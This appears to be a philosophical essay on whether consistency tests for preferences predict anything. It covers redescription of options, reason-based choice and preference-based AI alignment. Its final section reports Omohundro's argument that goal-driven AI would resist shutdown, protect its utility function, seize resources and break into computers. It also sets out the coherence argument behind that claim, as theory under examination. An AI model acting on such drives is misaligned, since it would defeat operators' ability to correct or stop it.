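Sen (2012), in *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?*, answers yes but allows that there are still pragmatic reasons for testing choices for internal consistency. Such testing is reasonable for grocery shopping, since few people want apples to be expensive, but the test depends on a factual assumption about what shoppers want.

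Preferences that depend on the alternatives don't always produce cycles. Suppose a regretful drinker values tea at 3, coffee at 2 and milk at 1, but subtracts half the value of whatever they turn down. Tea is then worth 2 when the alternative is coffee and 2.5 when it is milk, yet the drinker still picks tea over coffee, coffee over milk and tea over milk. Handfield's *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity* argues that, in general, this sort of dependence may be necessary for a cycle but is not sufficient.

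### Maurice's holiday

In *Can a Humean be moderate?*, the philosopher John Broome (1993) turns the problem of redescription into an argument about what reason can require. He calls people Humeans if they believe that no preference is irrational in itself. The name comes from David Hume, who wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. Moderate Humeans, unlike extreme ones, also believe that some preferences are irrational in combination. They require people to prefer the means that serve their ends and to satisfy consistency conditions such as transitivity. According to *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024), the axioms of decision theory, read as rules for rational agents, formally state this moderate view.

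In Broome's example, a traveller called Maurice prefers staying at home ($H$) to visiting Rome ($R$), because cities bore him. He prefers Rome to mountaineering ($M$), because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to turn down a climb to stay home. Choosing Rome over mountaineering doesn't trouble him in the same way, because it seems cultured.

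Maurice's preferences run in a circle. He can break it by distinguishing staying at home when he could have gone to Rome ($H_r$) from staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering ($H_m$). Only the latter is cowardly, so his ranking becomes

$$H_r \succ R \succ M \succ H_m.$$

Mamou reconstructs Broome's argument in seven steps, which go roughly as follows:

1. Rational preferences are transitive.
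2. Maurice's preferences seem rational, but they form a cycle.
3. If $H_r$ and $H_m$ are different options, his preferences are transitive after all.
4. The same move can remove any cycle, so if every redescription is legitimate, transitivity forbids nothing.
5. To prevent this, we must either refuse to count some options as different or require people to be indifferent between them.
6. Moderate Humeans cannot accept either restriction.
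7. They must therefore become extreme Humeans or stop being Humeans.

The fourth step is easy to prove for choices. Label every option with the menu it appears on, so that "tea from a menu of tea and coffee" differs from "tea from a menu of tea and milk". Each choice then compares only options with the same label, and no chain of comparisons can lead from one menu to another. Give each option the person chooses a utility of 1, and every other option 0. These numbers rationalise all the choices, whatever they were. If the person chooses differently from the same menu on different days, we can add the date to the label. (A similar trick produces a utility function for anything an artificial agent might do.)

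Filipović gives an example in which the redescription is harder to accept. Herb wants only a high return on his investments. But he hates buying Fiat shares when the alternative is Volkswagen, and hates buying Volkswagen when the alternative is Renault. Between Fiat and Renault, he thinks Fiat is a good buy. So he prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. We can break this cycle as we broke Maurice's, by distinguishing Fiat-instead-of-Renault from Fiat-instead-of-Volkswagen. Most people would understand Maurice's reason for his distinction, and Herb has no such reason, but transitivity alone gives us no basis for accepting one distinction and rejecting the other.

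### Broome's two restrictions

Broome suggested two ways to limit redescription. His principle of individuation counts outcomes as different only if the difference makes it rational to prefer one to the other. His requirement of indifference lets us distinguish outcomes as finely as we like, but forbids a preference between two of them unless some difference makes that preference rational.

Suppose that looking like a coward is not a good enough reason for Maurice's distinction. The principle of individuation then treats $H_r$ and $H_m$ as the same option, so his ranking is cyclic again. The requirement of indifference treats them as different options but requires him to rank them equally. Since he prefers $H_r$ to Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to $H_m$, transitivity requires him to prefer $H_r$ to $H_m$, so he must violate either transitivity or the requirement of indifference.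 Broome regarded the principle of individuation and the requirement of indifference as essentially the same condition. He would accept Maurice's distinction if it really is cowardly to stay at home after turning down a climb, because that would make staying at home worse.

Both restrictions require a judgement about which differences can justify a preference. If we tell Maurice that it is irrational to prefer $H_r$ to $H_m$, we are criticising a single preference for its content, even if it is consistent with all his others. Humeans believe that no preference is irrational for its content alone. But Broome argued that if they reject both restrictions, they must accept that "rationality does not constrain practical preferences", meaning preferences between options that a person could choose between.

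Broome's own position also has a difficulty, because it needs an account of which facts make an outcome better or worse. Filipović supposes that Maurice would watch a documentary about mountains at home, and would feel silly doing so if he had just refused to climb one. That feeling may make staying at home worse, or it may be only a passing thought that shouldn't affect his ranking. Filipović argues that we can hardly decide whether the outcome has become worse without first deciding whether Maurice's preference makes sense. This is a fair criticism of Broome's remedy, but it doesn't help the Humeans, since Broome's argument against them needs only the premise that some restriction is necessary.

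Moderate Humeans can do better by using their rule about means and ends. A Fiat share pays the same return whichever other share Herb could have bought. If he cares only about returns, he should be indifferent between Fiat-instead-of-Renault and Fiat-instead-of-Volkswagen, so Humeans can call his preferences irrational by his own standards without criticising his wish for money. If he also cares, for its own sake, about not buying Fiat when he could have had Volkswagen, then money isn't his only end, and Humeans should accept his preferences as strange but rational.

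Broome could reply that any pattern of choices is still rational for somebody with suitable ends. That is true, so transitivity alone can't rule out any pattern, but it can rule out the combination of Herb's choices and his ends. This is close to Sen's conclusion, because we can't infer Herb's ends from his record of purchases.

### Asking about impossible choices

In 1996 the philosopher James Dreier tried to show that transitivity still rules out some preferences after the options are redescribed. If Maurice prefers $H_r$ to Rome and Rome to mountaineering, he must also prefer $H_r$ to mountaineering. Nobody can offer him that choice, because once mountaineering is the alternative, staying at home is $H_m$. But he can imagine staying at home without being a coward, and ask whether he would like that better than a climb. If he wouldn't, his preferences are intransitive even on his own description.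 Dreier also thought Maurice irrational if he hadn't noticed that his preferences formed a circle, or had noticed but didn't care what he was turning down.

Mamou objects by describing two more travellers. Mauricette has the same circular preferences as Maurice but for other reasons. She prefers mountaineering to staying at home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. But she prefers staying at home to Rome, because she gets homesick in Rome when she could have stayed at home. Nothing here suggests that she prefers $H_r$ to mountaineering, so she would fail the test for Maurice even though her preferences make sense. Alanis has the same reasons as Mauricette but also prefers $H_r$ to mountaineering, because she enjoys the relief of not being homesick in Rome. She passes the test, although this preference isn't why her preferences are circular.

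Dreier could answer that we should ask each traveller about the distinction they actually draw. Mauricette distinguishes between two trips to Rome, not two ways of staying at home. She ranks Rome-instead-of-mountaineering first, then mountaineering, then home, and last Rome-instead-of-home. So we should ask her whether she would prefer Rome without the homesickness to staying at home, and she probably would. Mamou expects a reply like this and complains that people would have to check a great many impossible comparisons before they could call themselves rational. But they need to check only the comparisons that their own explanation brings in.

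Filipović's objection is harder to answer. Herb may well prefer Fiat-instead-of-Renault to Volkswagen, and give the right answer to every other hypothetical question. If so, he passes the test, as would anyone else with circular preferences and a matching set of answers. The test can detect people who haven't thought about their preferences, but it can't rule out any pattern of choices. It also depends on stated preferences, because no choice Maurice could make would show whether he prefers $H_r$ to mountaineering, so economists who accept only choices as evidence can't use it.

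Decision theory often requires agents to compare impossible options. Savage's theory requires the agent to rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, once the outcomes mention the weather, one of these assignments gives the agent "lemonade in hot weather" in a state where the weather is cold. Redescribing the outcomes to reconcile the mother's preferences with the axioms creates the same problem. If one outcome is "Abigail wins a fair toss", von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory requires the mother to rank a lottery that gives this outcome for certain, though a toss that Abigail is certain to win isn't fair. More detailed outcomes make the axioms more plausible, but they also require the agent to rank more impossible options.

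### The features an agent cares about

A label that only names the menu is a poor basis for prediction. Suppose the host now offers the guest a big pear and a small pear. If we know only that the guest took the small apple from a menu of two apples, we can't predict anything, because the new menu has a new label. If we know that the guest doesn't want to leave the host with the worse fruit, we can predict that the guest will take the small pear, and would take the big one if the host had asked for something small.

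The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in 1991 that what people really desire are the properties of outcomes. In Mamou's illustration, John wants to go to the cinema, but his mother wants him to spend the evening with her. An evening at the cinema has one property that attracts him, the film, and another that puts him off, his mother's disappointment. Decision theory starts from John's attitude to the whole evening. Pettit concluded that the theory is incomplete, because it neither explains how properties motivate people nor settles when two outcomes are the same. He thought the missing account should come from our everyday practice of explaining what people do.

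Mamou finds this last step unsupported, and everyday explanation may indeed be a poor guide to some agents. But Pettit's view explains why the redescriptions of the guest's and Maurice's choices seem better than a list of menus. Each redescription picks out a property that other choices could share. The view still doesn't exclude Herb, because "bought when Volkswagen was available" is also a property, and somebody could care about it.

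Neumann (2007), in *Choosing and Describing*, holds that the inconsistencies in Sen's examples disappear once we describe the options by every feature relevant to the decision. In one example, an agent always takes the second-largest slice of cake. Offered slices of 100 and 120 grams, the agent takes the 100-gram slice. If the host adds a 140-gram slice, the agent takes the 120-gram one. The agent's preference between the first two slices has reversed if we describe them by weight, but not if we describe them by rank, because the agent chose the second-largest slice both times.

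Neumann points out that "second-largest" describes the slice without referring to a norm. Anyone can check it by weighing the slices. So a theorist who knows which features the agent responds to can test whether its choices are consistent without knowing its motive, which might be politeness, a diet or a superstition about big slices.

But weighing the slices can't show that rank matters and weight doesn't. Both descriptions are true of every slice, and the choices fit a simple rule only under one of them. A theorist could try several descriptions, keep the one that gives the simplest rule, and check it against new plates of cake. This is a sensible way to find out what the agent cares about, but it no longer tests consistency alone, because a failure might mean either that the agent is inconsistent or that the theorist hasn't found the right description. Neumann accepts that the resulting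 idea of consistency is "less aggressive" than the usual one.

### Settling relevance in advance

Mamou agrees that a description should include everything the agent cares about, but thinks Broome is wrong to demand this of decision theory. In a textbook problem about bets on the colour of a ball, the outcomes are described as sums of money, on the assumption that we don't care about the colour for its own sake. Every decision problem comes with a similar assumption, which Mamou calls the relevance claim. The axioms then apply to the description we are given, and we can't use them to check whether it is the right one.

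On this view Maurice can't switch between descriptions whenever it suits him. Either $\{H, R, M\}$ includes everything he cares about and his preferences are irrational, or it leaves out cowardice and he must use $\{H_r, H_m, R, M\}$. Mamou concludes that Broome's sixth step is false. Moderate Humeanism is a view about preferences under a given description, so its defenders can let a separate theory limit which descriptions are allowed.

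In a well-known experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told people that a disease was expected to kill 600 people and asked them to choose between two programmes. Most preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-third chance of saving all 600. But when the certain option was that 400 people would die, most preferred the gamble, a one-third chance that nobody would die. Since 200 survivors out of 600 means 400 deaths, theorists usually call these preferences inconsistent. Mamou notes that they must assume people care only about the number of deaths, not about whether a programme saves people or lets them die.

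Jeffrey's theory might seem to avoid the problem, because it gives a proposition the same desirability however finely we divide it. Let $c$ be the proposition that Maurice looks like a coward. The desirability of staying at home is then

$$Des(H) = Des(H \wedge \neg c)\,P(\neg c \mid H) + Des(H \wedge c)\,P(c \mid H).$$

Suppose staying at home is worth 10 without cowardice and 0 with it, while Rome is worth 6 and mountaineering 4. If Maurice doesn't yet know the alternative and gives cowardice a probability of one half, staying at home is worth 5. It then ranks between Rome and mountaineering, and there is no cycle. Once he learns the alternative, the probability of cowardice becomes 0 or 1, so staying at home is worth 10 or 0. The formula shows where the apparent cycle comes from, but we had to add cowardice ourselves and choose how much it lowers the value of staying at home. Mamou likewise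 concludes that Jeffrey's theory doesn't settle whether Maurice is rational.

Filipović doubts that moving the question to a separate theory solves anything. If the relevant features are whatever the agent cares about, Herb can say he cares whether Fiat appears beside Volkswagen. His own interests would then decide both what counts as an option and how he ranks it, so he would hardly ever count as inconsistent. If Herb's claim doesn't settle the matter, the separate theory has to include a judgement about what people may reasonably care about, which Broome said the Humean couldn't accept. Mamou admits that an argument against Humeanism might still succeed at this earlier stage.

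This dilemma is serious for a theory of what agents ought to prefer. Predicting Herb's choices is easier, because a theorist only needs to find out which differences he responds to, even if responding to them is foolish. But those differences are still part of the content of his preferences, and the axioms don't specify them.

### Trading with Maurice

The usual defence of transitivity, that people with circular preferences will pay for a series of trades that leaves them where they started, doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose Maurice has a ticket for a mountaineering trip. He pays a trader a little to exchange it for a trip to Rome, and then a little more to stay at home. The trader then offers him the mountaineering trip again. Maurice thinks it would be cowardly to refuse, so he pays to take it. He has paid three times to get back his original ticket, yet at every step he followed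 the transitive ranking $H_r \succ R \succ M \succ H_m$, where $H_r$ is staying at home rather than going to Rome and $H_m$ is staying at home rather than going mountaineering.

Broome dismissed this as sharp practice, like stealing Maurice's shirt and selling it back to him. By offering the climb, the trader turned a comfortable stay at home into a cowardly one. Filipović replies that the trader knew nothing that Maurice didn't, and that the argument was supposed to show how transitive preferences protect people from this sort of trade. Broome seems right that Maurice's loss doesn't show he was irrational. But then the argument can't defend transitivity for finely described options, since someone whose preferences over them are transitive can still lose money this way.

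Filipović would keep the descriptions coarse and give up transitivity as a universal rule. An option should be something a person could have whatever the alternatives were, such as a trip to Rome. This still allows some distinctions based on history. A stolen $100 differs from a gift of $100, because a person could have either one whatever else was on offer. Maurice's preferences over the three holidays are then intransitive but rational. He can avoid the trader by taking the first holiday he finds acceptable, a method the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing.

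This proposal removes the labels that made every choice consistent, but it doesn't determine which remaining differences matter. Two $100 notes have different serial numbers, and a person could have either note whatever the alternatives were. We treat them as the same option because hardly anyone cares about serial numbers, though a collector might. The proposal also leaves Maurice without a utility function for his holidays. If somebody offers him all three at once, we can't predict his choice from his circular preferences, but his boredom, fear and dislike of cowardice give us some basis for a prediction.

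### Forbidden options

Bossert and Suzumura also keep the options coarse, but they save the ranking by recording a norm separately. They represent a norm as a set $N$ of pairs, each consisting of a menu and an option that the norm forbids people to choose from that menu. The norm must leave at least one permitted option on every menu. Write $A_N(S)$ for the permitted options on menu $S$. A ranking $\succeq$ rationalises the choices, given the norm, if for every menu $S$ and every option $x$ on it,

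$$x \in C(S) \iff x \in A_N(S) \ \text{ and } \ x \succeq y \text{ for every } y \in A_N(S).$$

In the last-apple case, $N$ contains only the pair $(\{x, y\}, y)$. With one apple in the basket, taking nothing is the only permitted option, so the guest takes nothing. With two apples, everything is permitted and the guest takes $y$. A ranking with $y$ at the top explains both choices. For the guest with the cyclic choices, it is enough to forbid taking the big apple when the alternative is the small one. The remaining choices rank the big apple over the orange and the orange over the small apple. (Whether such a guest prefers to be polite, or obeys a rule against their own preference, is a question that Sen discussed under the name of commitment.)

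Bossert and Suzumura adapt revealed preference in the same way, so that choosing $x$ reveals a preference for $x$ only over options that the norm permitted at the time. Their first theorem gives a necessary and sufficient condition for some relation, not necessarily transitive, to rationalise a person's choices. If the choices reveal a permitted option on a menu to be at least as good as every permitted option on that menu, it must be among those the person chooses from the menu. They give further conditions for transitive rankings.

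The theorem applies to any norm, so we cannot use it to find out which norm a person follows. If $N$ forbids everything on each menu except what the person chose, then all the permitted options are chosen, and a ranking that is indifferent between everything rationalises the choices. Herb's choices would pass if we gave him a norm against buying Fiat when Volkswagen is available. Bossert and Suzumura don't recommend arbitrary norms, but their condition is a meaningful test only if we have independent reason to believe that a person follows the norm in question.

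If we fix the norm in advance, some choices do turn out to be inconsistent. Suppose the only norm is against taking the last apple, and a guest takes an apple from a basket of two. On another evening the basket holds two apples and an orange, and the guest takes nothing. By passing up both apples, the guest revealed that taking nothing was at least as good as taking either of them, so it should also have been among the guest's choices from the first basket. We could excuse the guest by adding a norm against taking apples when oranges are present, but we would want some evidence that anyone follows it.

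## When the same ranking rests on different reasons

Even when an agent chooses consistently and everyone agrees on how to describe its options, its choices may not show what it is responding to. Suppose two cleaning robots are choosing which room to enter next, and both rank room A above room B and room B above room C. The first robot prefers dirtier rooms, and the second prefers rooms nearer its charger. Their rankings match because the dirtier rooms happen to be nearer the charger. If the owner then opens room D, which is clean and right beside the charger, the two robots will rank it differently.

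| Room | Dirt | Position | First robot's utility | Second robot's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Filthy | Beside the charger | 1 | 1 |
| B | Dusty | Halfway down the hall | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| C | Clean | Far end of the hall | 0 | 0 |
| D | Clean | Beside the charger | 0 | 1 |

These utilities assume that each robot is indifferent between B and an even chance of A or C, so the robots also agree about every gamble on the first three rooms. But if the owner offers them B and D, the first robot goes to B and the second to D. An observer could have predicted both choices by knowing what each robot was responding to, but could not have predicted either from their utilities for A, B and C alone.

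The robots' rankings can diverge even without a new room. If the owner moves the charger to the far end of the hall, the second robot reverses its ranking of A, B and C, while the first keeps the same ranking.

A preference theorist can correctly answer that the robots never had the same preference ordering. Their rankings agree on three rooms and differ on four, so a ranking of every possible room would tell them apart. But nobody could write out such a ranking pair by pair. If rooms differ in just ten features, each present or absent, there are 1,024 kinds of room and 523,776 pairs to compare. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that a bare list of comparisons would also give little guidance in new situations, and that utility functions are useful in practice because engineers usually make them compact. "The dirtier the better" is a compact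 rule that covers every room, but anyone who writes it down has specified the content of the robot's preferences as well as their order.

### Deriving preferences from properties

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, develop a formal theory from the idea, which Pettit also held, that agents care about the properties of their options. An agent notices some of these properties and ignores the rest. Let $M$ be the set of properties that motivate the agent, and let $x_M$ be the ones that option $x$ has. The agent also has a "weighing relation" $\geq$, which ranks combinations of properties. Together these determine its ranking of options:

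$$x \succeq_M y \iff x_M \geq y_M.$$

For the first robot, $M$ contains "filthy", "dusty" and "clean", which it ranks in that order. Room D then looks exactly like room C, since both are just clean. For the second robot, $M$ contains the three positions, and D looks exactly like A. The two rankings therefore extend to the new room in different ways:

$$A \succ B \succ C \sim D \qquad \text{and} \qquad A \sim D \succ B \succ C.$$

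This works because D is a new combination of familiar properties. If D were filthier than any room the first robot had seen, we would need another assumption, such as that more dirt is always better.

Dietrich and List describe bolder and more cautious ways to predict choices from an agent's reasons. A cautious observer predicts a choice only if the new menu offers the same complete combinations of properties as some earlier menu. No earlier room was both clean and beside the charger, so this observer makes no prediction about B and D. A "semi-courageous" observer ignores the properties that don't motivate the agent. For the first robot, this makes the choice between B and D equivalent to the choice between B and C, so the observer predicts B.

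Circumstances may also affect which properties matter. The first robot might choose by dirt when its battery is full and by distance when the battery is low. A semi-courageous observer who has seen the robot only with a full battery makes no prediction about what it will do with a low one. A "courageous" observer assumes that the battery makes no difference until there is evidence that it does. Dietrich and List prove that each method is accurate under a suitable condition. For the semi-courageous observer, the condition is that the reasons explaining the choices so far are part of an explanation of all the agent's choices, including unobserved ones. This condition is demanding, and a short or unrepresentative record gives little reason to think it holds.

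A new option can even change an agent's choice among the old ones. In one of Dietrich and List's examples, Polite Pauline avoids taking the last fruit of its kind and picks the largest of the others. Weak-willed William does the same unless he smells chocolate, in which case he takes the largest fruit in the basket. From a basket of two small apples and a big banana, both take an apple. If the host adds a small chocolate-covered pear, Pauline still takes an apple, but William takes the banana.

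### Finding the reasons

So far we have assumed that the observer knows the agent's reasons, but the choices among A, B and C are equally consistent with caring about dirt and with caring about distance. Schwarz gives a similar example in *Dietrich and List on reasons*. Somebody prefers coffee to peppermint tea for its taste, and the coffee comes in a red cup and the tea in a blue one. A theory that the drinker cares only about the cup's colour predicts the right choice, although colour isn't the reason.

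We could test whether colour matters by serving the tea in the red cup, just as the owner could test whether each robot responds to dirt or distance by offering it B and D. So a behaviourist can fairly say that choices reveal reasons too, as long as the options vary enough. But we would only think of swapping the cups if we already suspected that colour might matter. Dietrich and List also suggest asking people, measuring their brain responses and preferring simpler explanations. Simplicity doesn't help with the robots, because dirt and distance are equally simple explanations.

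Some differences in reasons don't show up in any record of past choices. For example, we could say that what William cares about changes when there is chocolate in the basket, or that he always cares about the same things, including whether there is chocolate in the basket. Dietrich and List prove that the second kind of description is always possible.

Schwarz also argues that their theory covers only one of two kinds of reason. Rain is a reason to carry an umbrella, but most people who carry one don't care about rain for its own sake. They want to stay dry, and an umbrella helps when it rains. Likewise, the second robot may go to nearby rooms because it values nearness, or because short trips save power. If the owner fits a spare battery, the robot may change its behaviour if it was saving power, but not if it values nearness. Knowing which properties an agent responds to is therefore much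 better than knowing only its ranking, but it may still leave the agent's motive open.

### How preferences change

Decision theorists usually attribute changes in preference to new information. A diner who learns that a restaurant has closed no longer wants to go there, but still ranks complete outcomes in the same order, preferring a good dinner to a locked door. Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, allow this ranking to change too, because different properties of the outcomes may come to motivate the agent.

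In their example, a policymaker prefers invading an oil-producing country to investing in renewable energy, but changes their mind after beginning to care about whether a policy leads to war. Suppose the invasion would bring cheap oil and war, and the investment neither. We can represent the policymaker by a single weighing relation:

$$\{\text{cheap oil}\} > \varnothing > \{\text{cheap oil, war}\}.$$

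When only oil matters, the invasion counts as $\{\text{cheap oil}\}$ and the investment as the empty set $\varnothing$, so the policymaker prefers the invasion. Once war matters too, the invasion counts as $\{\text{cheap oil, war}\}$ and ranks below the investment. The policymaker may have known all along that the invasion meant war without really understanding what war involves. The weighing relation stays the same, and only $M$ changes.

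Dietrich and List prove that, under a mild condition on which sets of properties can motivate an agent, a single weighing relation produces all of the agent's preferences if and only if they satisfy two axioms. Under the first axiom, the agent is indifferent between options that have the same motivating properties. Under the second, the agent's preference between two options doesn't change when a new property begins to motivate the agent but neither option has it.

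Dietrich and List also consider an apparent counterexample to the second axiom. A diner prefers McDonald's to a vegan restaurant. The diner then starts to care about having Bordeaux with dinner, becomes more sophisticated about food in general, and now prefers the vegan restaurant, although neither place serves wine. They reply that a second property, sophisticated food, must have begun to matter as well. This is plausible, but the axiom can't fail if we can always add another property after the fact.

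*Where do preferences come from?* (Dietrich and List, 2012) answers the general worry by adding assumptions that observers can test. For example, if at most three properties can motivate an agent at once, the agent can't sort its options into more than $2^3 = 8$ levels. The theory is therefore testable only together with a claim about what can motivate the agent, and the axioms don't provide that claim.

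A consistent ranking may even rest on reasons that are themselves ranked in a circle. Dietrich and List describe a buyer choosing between a Hummer, which is fast and big, a Beetle, which is fast and green, and a Hybrid, which is big and green. The buyer's ranking of the cars is transitive whichever properties matter, but the weighing relation puts fast above big, big above green, and green above fast. This circle doesn't appear in the ranking of the cars because no available car has just one of the three properties.

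The difference in reasons can show up in the buyer's choices if the buyer compares two cars at a time and notices only the properties on which they differ. The Beetle then beats the Hybrid because fast beats big, the Hybrid beats the Hummer because green beats fast, and the Hummer beats the Beetle because big beats green. Somebody who had seen only how the buyer ranks the cars with all three properties in mind could not have predicted this cycle.

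### Sympathy and commitment

Amartya Sen's essay "Rational Fools" (1977) distinguishes two reasons for helping other people, sympathy and commitment. Someone who tries to stop torture because hearing about it makes them feel ill acts from sympathy, and is partly looking after their own welfare. If hearing about it doesn't make them feel any worse off, but they think torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, they act from commitment. They may then knowingly choose something that leaves them worse off than another available option.

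In Sen's story, two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and is annoyed when he takes the large one. The second boy asks which apple the first would have taken. The first says the small one, and the second replies that he has nothing to complain about, since he got it. Sen observed that the first boy would have lost nothing if he had meant to take the small apple out of sympathy. His annoyance suggests that he would have taken it out of commitment, perhaps to a rule of good manners that he expected his friend to follow too.

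A sympathetic boy and a committed one would both take the small apple, so this choice doesn't distinguish them. But if each had to share with somebody he disliked, the sympathetic boy might well take the large apple, while the committed boy would still take the small one.

Sen complained that economists expected a single ordering to represent a person's interests, their welfare, their view of what ought to be done and their actual choices. These can differ when someone acts from commitment. The committed boy, for example, chooses the small apple even though the large one would be better for him. Sen suggested that we might need to rank the orderings themselves to describe someone who acts on one set of preferences but wishes they had another.

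Daniel Hausman replied that economists can keep a single ordering if they stop treating it as a measure of welfare. Preferences in his sense already take duties and manners into account, so the committed boy who chooses the small apple also prefers it. Hausman thought the difference between sympathy and commitment belongs in an account of how people form their preferences.

Dietrich and List's theory can represent commitment by including "permitted by the norm" among the properties that motivate the agent. The agent then ranks permitted options above forbidden ones, and the theorist needs only one weighing relation.

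Hausman seems right about how to use the word "preference", but his definition makes Sen's distinction harder to recover from the ranking. If a preference already includes sympathy, duty and appetite, an option's place in the ranking doesn't show how much each contributed. Under Hausman's definition, economists therefore have to study how preferences form in order to predict what either boy will do next.

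### Preferences as a stand-in for human values

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains language models on people's choices between pairs of answers, and developers often treat those choices as evidence of what people value. Suppose two raters both choose a short, accurate answer over a long, inaccurate one, the first because she cares about accuracy and the second because he cares about brevity. Their ratings are identical, but they will disagree when the accurate answer is the long one.

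Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the general approach "preferentist" and argue that preference is too thin a concept to represent human values. "Honest" and "healthy" are thick concepts because they both describe and evaluate something. Saying that somebody prefers one answer means only that the person ranks it above another. They argue that unless we know why, we are unlikely to extend the person's preferences to new options in ways the person would endorse.

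A designer could treat values as inputs to a utility function, for example by scoring each answer for helpfulness and honesty and then combining the scores. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see much merit in this, but object that using a single total means assuming people can always trade one value off against another. They also object that values aren't simple features a machine can observe. To judge whether an action was helpful, one has to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action made it easier.

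The second objection shows that a utility function's inputs are difficult to compute, but the function can still use them once they are computed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that people evaluate the options by several standards, combine the results where they can, and then decide. Apart from allowing some options to remain unranked, their model resembles what Schwarz calls multi-attribute utility theory. That theory assigns utilities to combinations of properties, and Schwarz regards it as the basis of Dietrich and List's theory. The critique is stronger against designers who collect only the final comparisons and never find out what the inputs were.

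Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, tried to measure how common this practice is. They began with four influential papers on training models from human feedback and found 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. They sorted these by citation count, discarded those that mentioned value alignment only in passing, and kept 94. Two annotators read each paper and answered 13 questions about it, such as whether it defined values and whether it treated them as preferences or principles.

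| Finding | Share of papers | Agreement between annotators on the question |
|---|---|---|
| Neither defines nor describes values | 79% | 75.1% |
| Treats values as measurable | 90% | 88.8% |
| Uses preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% | 85.5% |
| Uses utility maximisation | 87% | 84.2% |
| Describes values in a "thin" way | 66% | 52.8% |

Only 9 per cent of the papers based values on principles, and only 3 per cent described values in a "thick" way. The annotators agreed barely half the time about which descriptions were thin, so those figures are weak evidence. Smart and colleagues report overall agreement of around 85 per cent, but their rates for individual questions average about 70. The figures for preferences and utility maximisation are more reliable.

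The choice of starting papers matters more. One of the four has "human preferences" in its title, and two others have "human feedback". Papers that cite them are likely to use preferences too, so the review describes one influential tradition in alignment research rather than the whole field. Within that tradition, the review supports Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' complaint that researchers usually substitute preferences for values without explaining what values are.

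In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object that a preference ordering mixes values with impulses, addictions and social pressure, and they propose "thick models of value" instead. Somebody may put their career ahead of their relationships out of ambition or because other people expect it, and the ranking is the same either way. A company that treats every hour of scrolling as a preference for scrolling will therefore miss that a user wanted to keep in touch with friends.

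A thick model restricts what can count as a value. It might require that a value be part of living well and not merely a means to something else, or that people be able to justify it to each other. In one method, a language model interviews people about a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The questions are meant to move people past slogans such as "pro-life" and "pro-choice" to what they would pay attention to in choosing a reply, such as whether it was kind or supportive. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical and have few implementations.

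### Can the format stay neutral?

Preference theorists can defend leaving out such restrictions by appealing to Robbins's neutrality about people's ends. Some alignment researchers also value this neutrality. Smart and colleagues quote a 2018 paper in which Jan Leike and others describe their approach as "agnostic to the ethical paradigm", provided that people supply enough feedback.

Edelman and colleagues say that thick models can also be neutral, just as a grammar restricts what counts as a sentence without dictating what people say. But one of the things they would exclude is acquiring wealth, because they see it as merely a means to other ends. Although that is true for most people, a miser who loves money for its own sake would disagree, and the designer would have to either accept the miser's word or overrule it. Overruling the miser means taking a side on what is valuable, which a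 preference theorist doesn't have to do.

Edelman and colleagues make the strong counter-argument that preference theorists also take sides once they use their rankings. Economists who disregard choices made under addiction, or correct choices made with poor information, need a standard from outside the ranking to identify those choices. Even collecting preferences requires deciding what to ask, because there are infinitely many possible comparisons. To find out whether somebody values integrity, an interviewer has to know that a choice between telling the truth and being kind is a good one to ask about.

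Choosing questions this way requires guessing what people care about, which is different from judging what they ought to care about. Dietrich and List's format keeps the two separate. It can represent the miser as easily as a self-interested agent, who responds only to what affects them, or a utilitarian, who responds to everybody's welfare. A preference theorist can therefore include reasons in the model without judging whether they are good.

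That is enough to predict when a user will scroll. But a designer who wants to serve the user also has to decide whether a craving should count as much as the wish to see friends, and knowing that the user responds to both doesn't answer that question.

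## Whether calling an artificial agent a utility maximiser predicts anything

Some researchers have used the economist's model of an agent to try to predict how powerful AI systems will behave without knowing their goals. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) argued that systems able to improve themselves will converge on a design that comes from von Neumann's work on microeconomics. In "The Basic AI Drives", Omohundro (2008) added that such systems will work out what their goals are, express them as utility functions, protect those functions from change, protect themselves and acquire resources.

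Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, illustrated this with a robot that wants only to play chess. It can't play while it is switched off, so it will try to stop anyone from unplugging it. It can do more with extra computers, so it will try to break into some. Omohundro said the goal didn't matter, because the same pressures would apply to almost any other. He was predicting much more from an unspecified ranking than Robbins did. In Robbins's example, a bounty raised output only if producers cared at least a little about money.

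The economists' version of the idea is weaker. In 2015 David Parkes and Michael Wellman wrote in *Science* about "machina economicus", an artificial counterpart to economic man. Parkes told Harvard's engineering school that AI and economics share the idea of rationality, since researchers in both fields ask what an agent's objective is and what it knows. He and Wellman supposed that engineers might build something close to a rational agent, and asked what rules should govern an economy of such machines. Omohundro claimed that machines would become economic agents even if nobody designed them that way.

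### The coherence argument

The usual reason for believing this is the coherence argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. If we can't represent an agent as maximising expected utility, then in some situation it will follow a dominated strategy. Another strategy would have left it better off in some respect it cares about and worse off in none.
2. A sufficiently capable agent will avoid dominated strategies.
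3. So we will be able to represent such an agent as maximising expected utility.
4. An agent that maximises expected utility will pursue goals, and will therefore tend to protect itself and gather resources.

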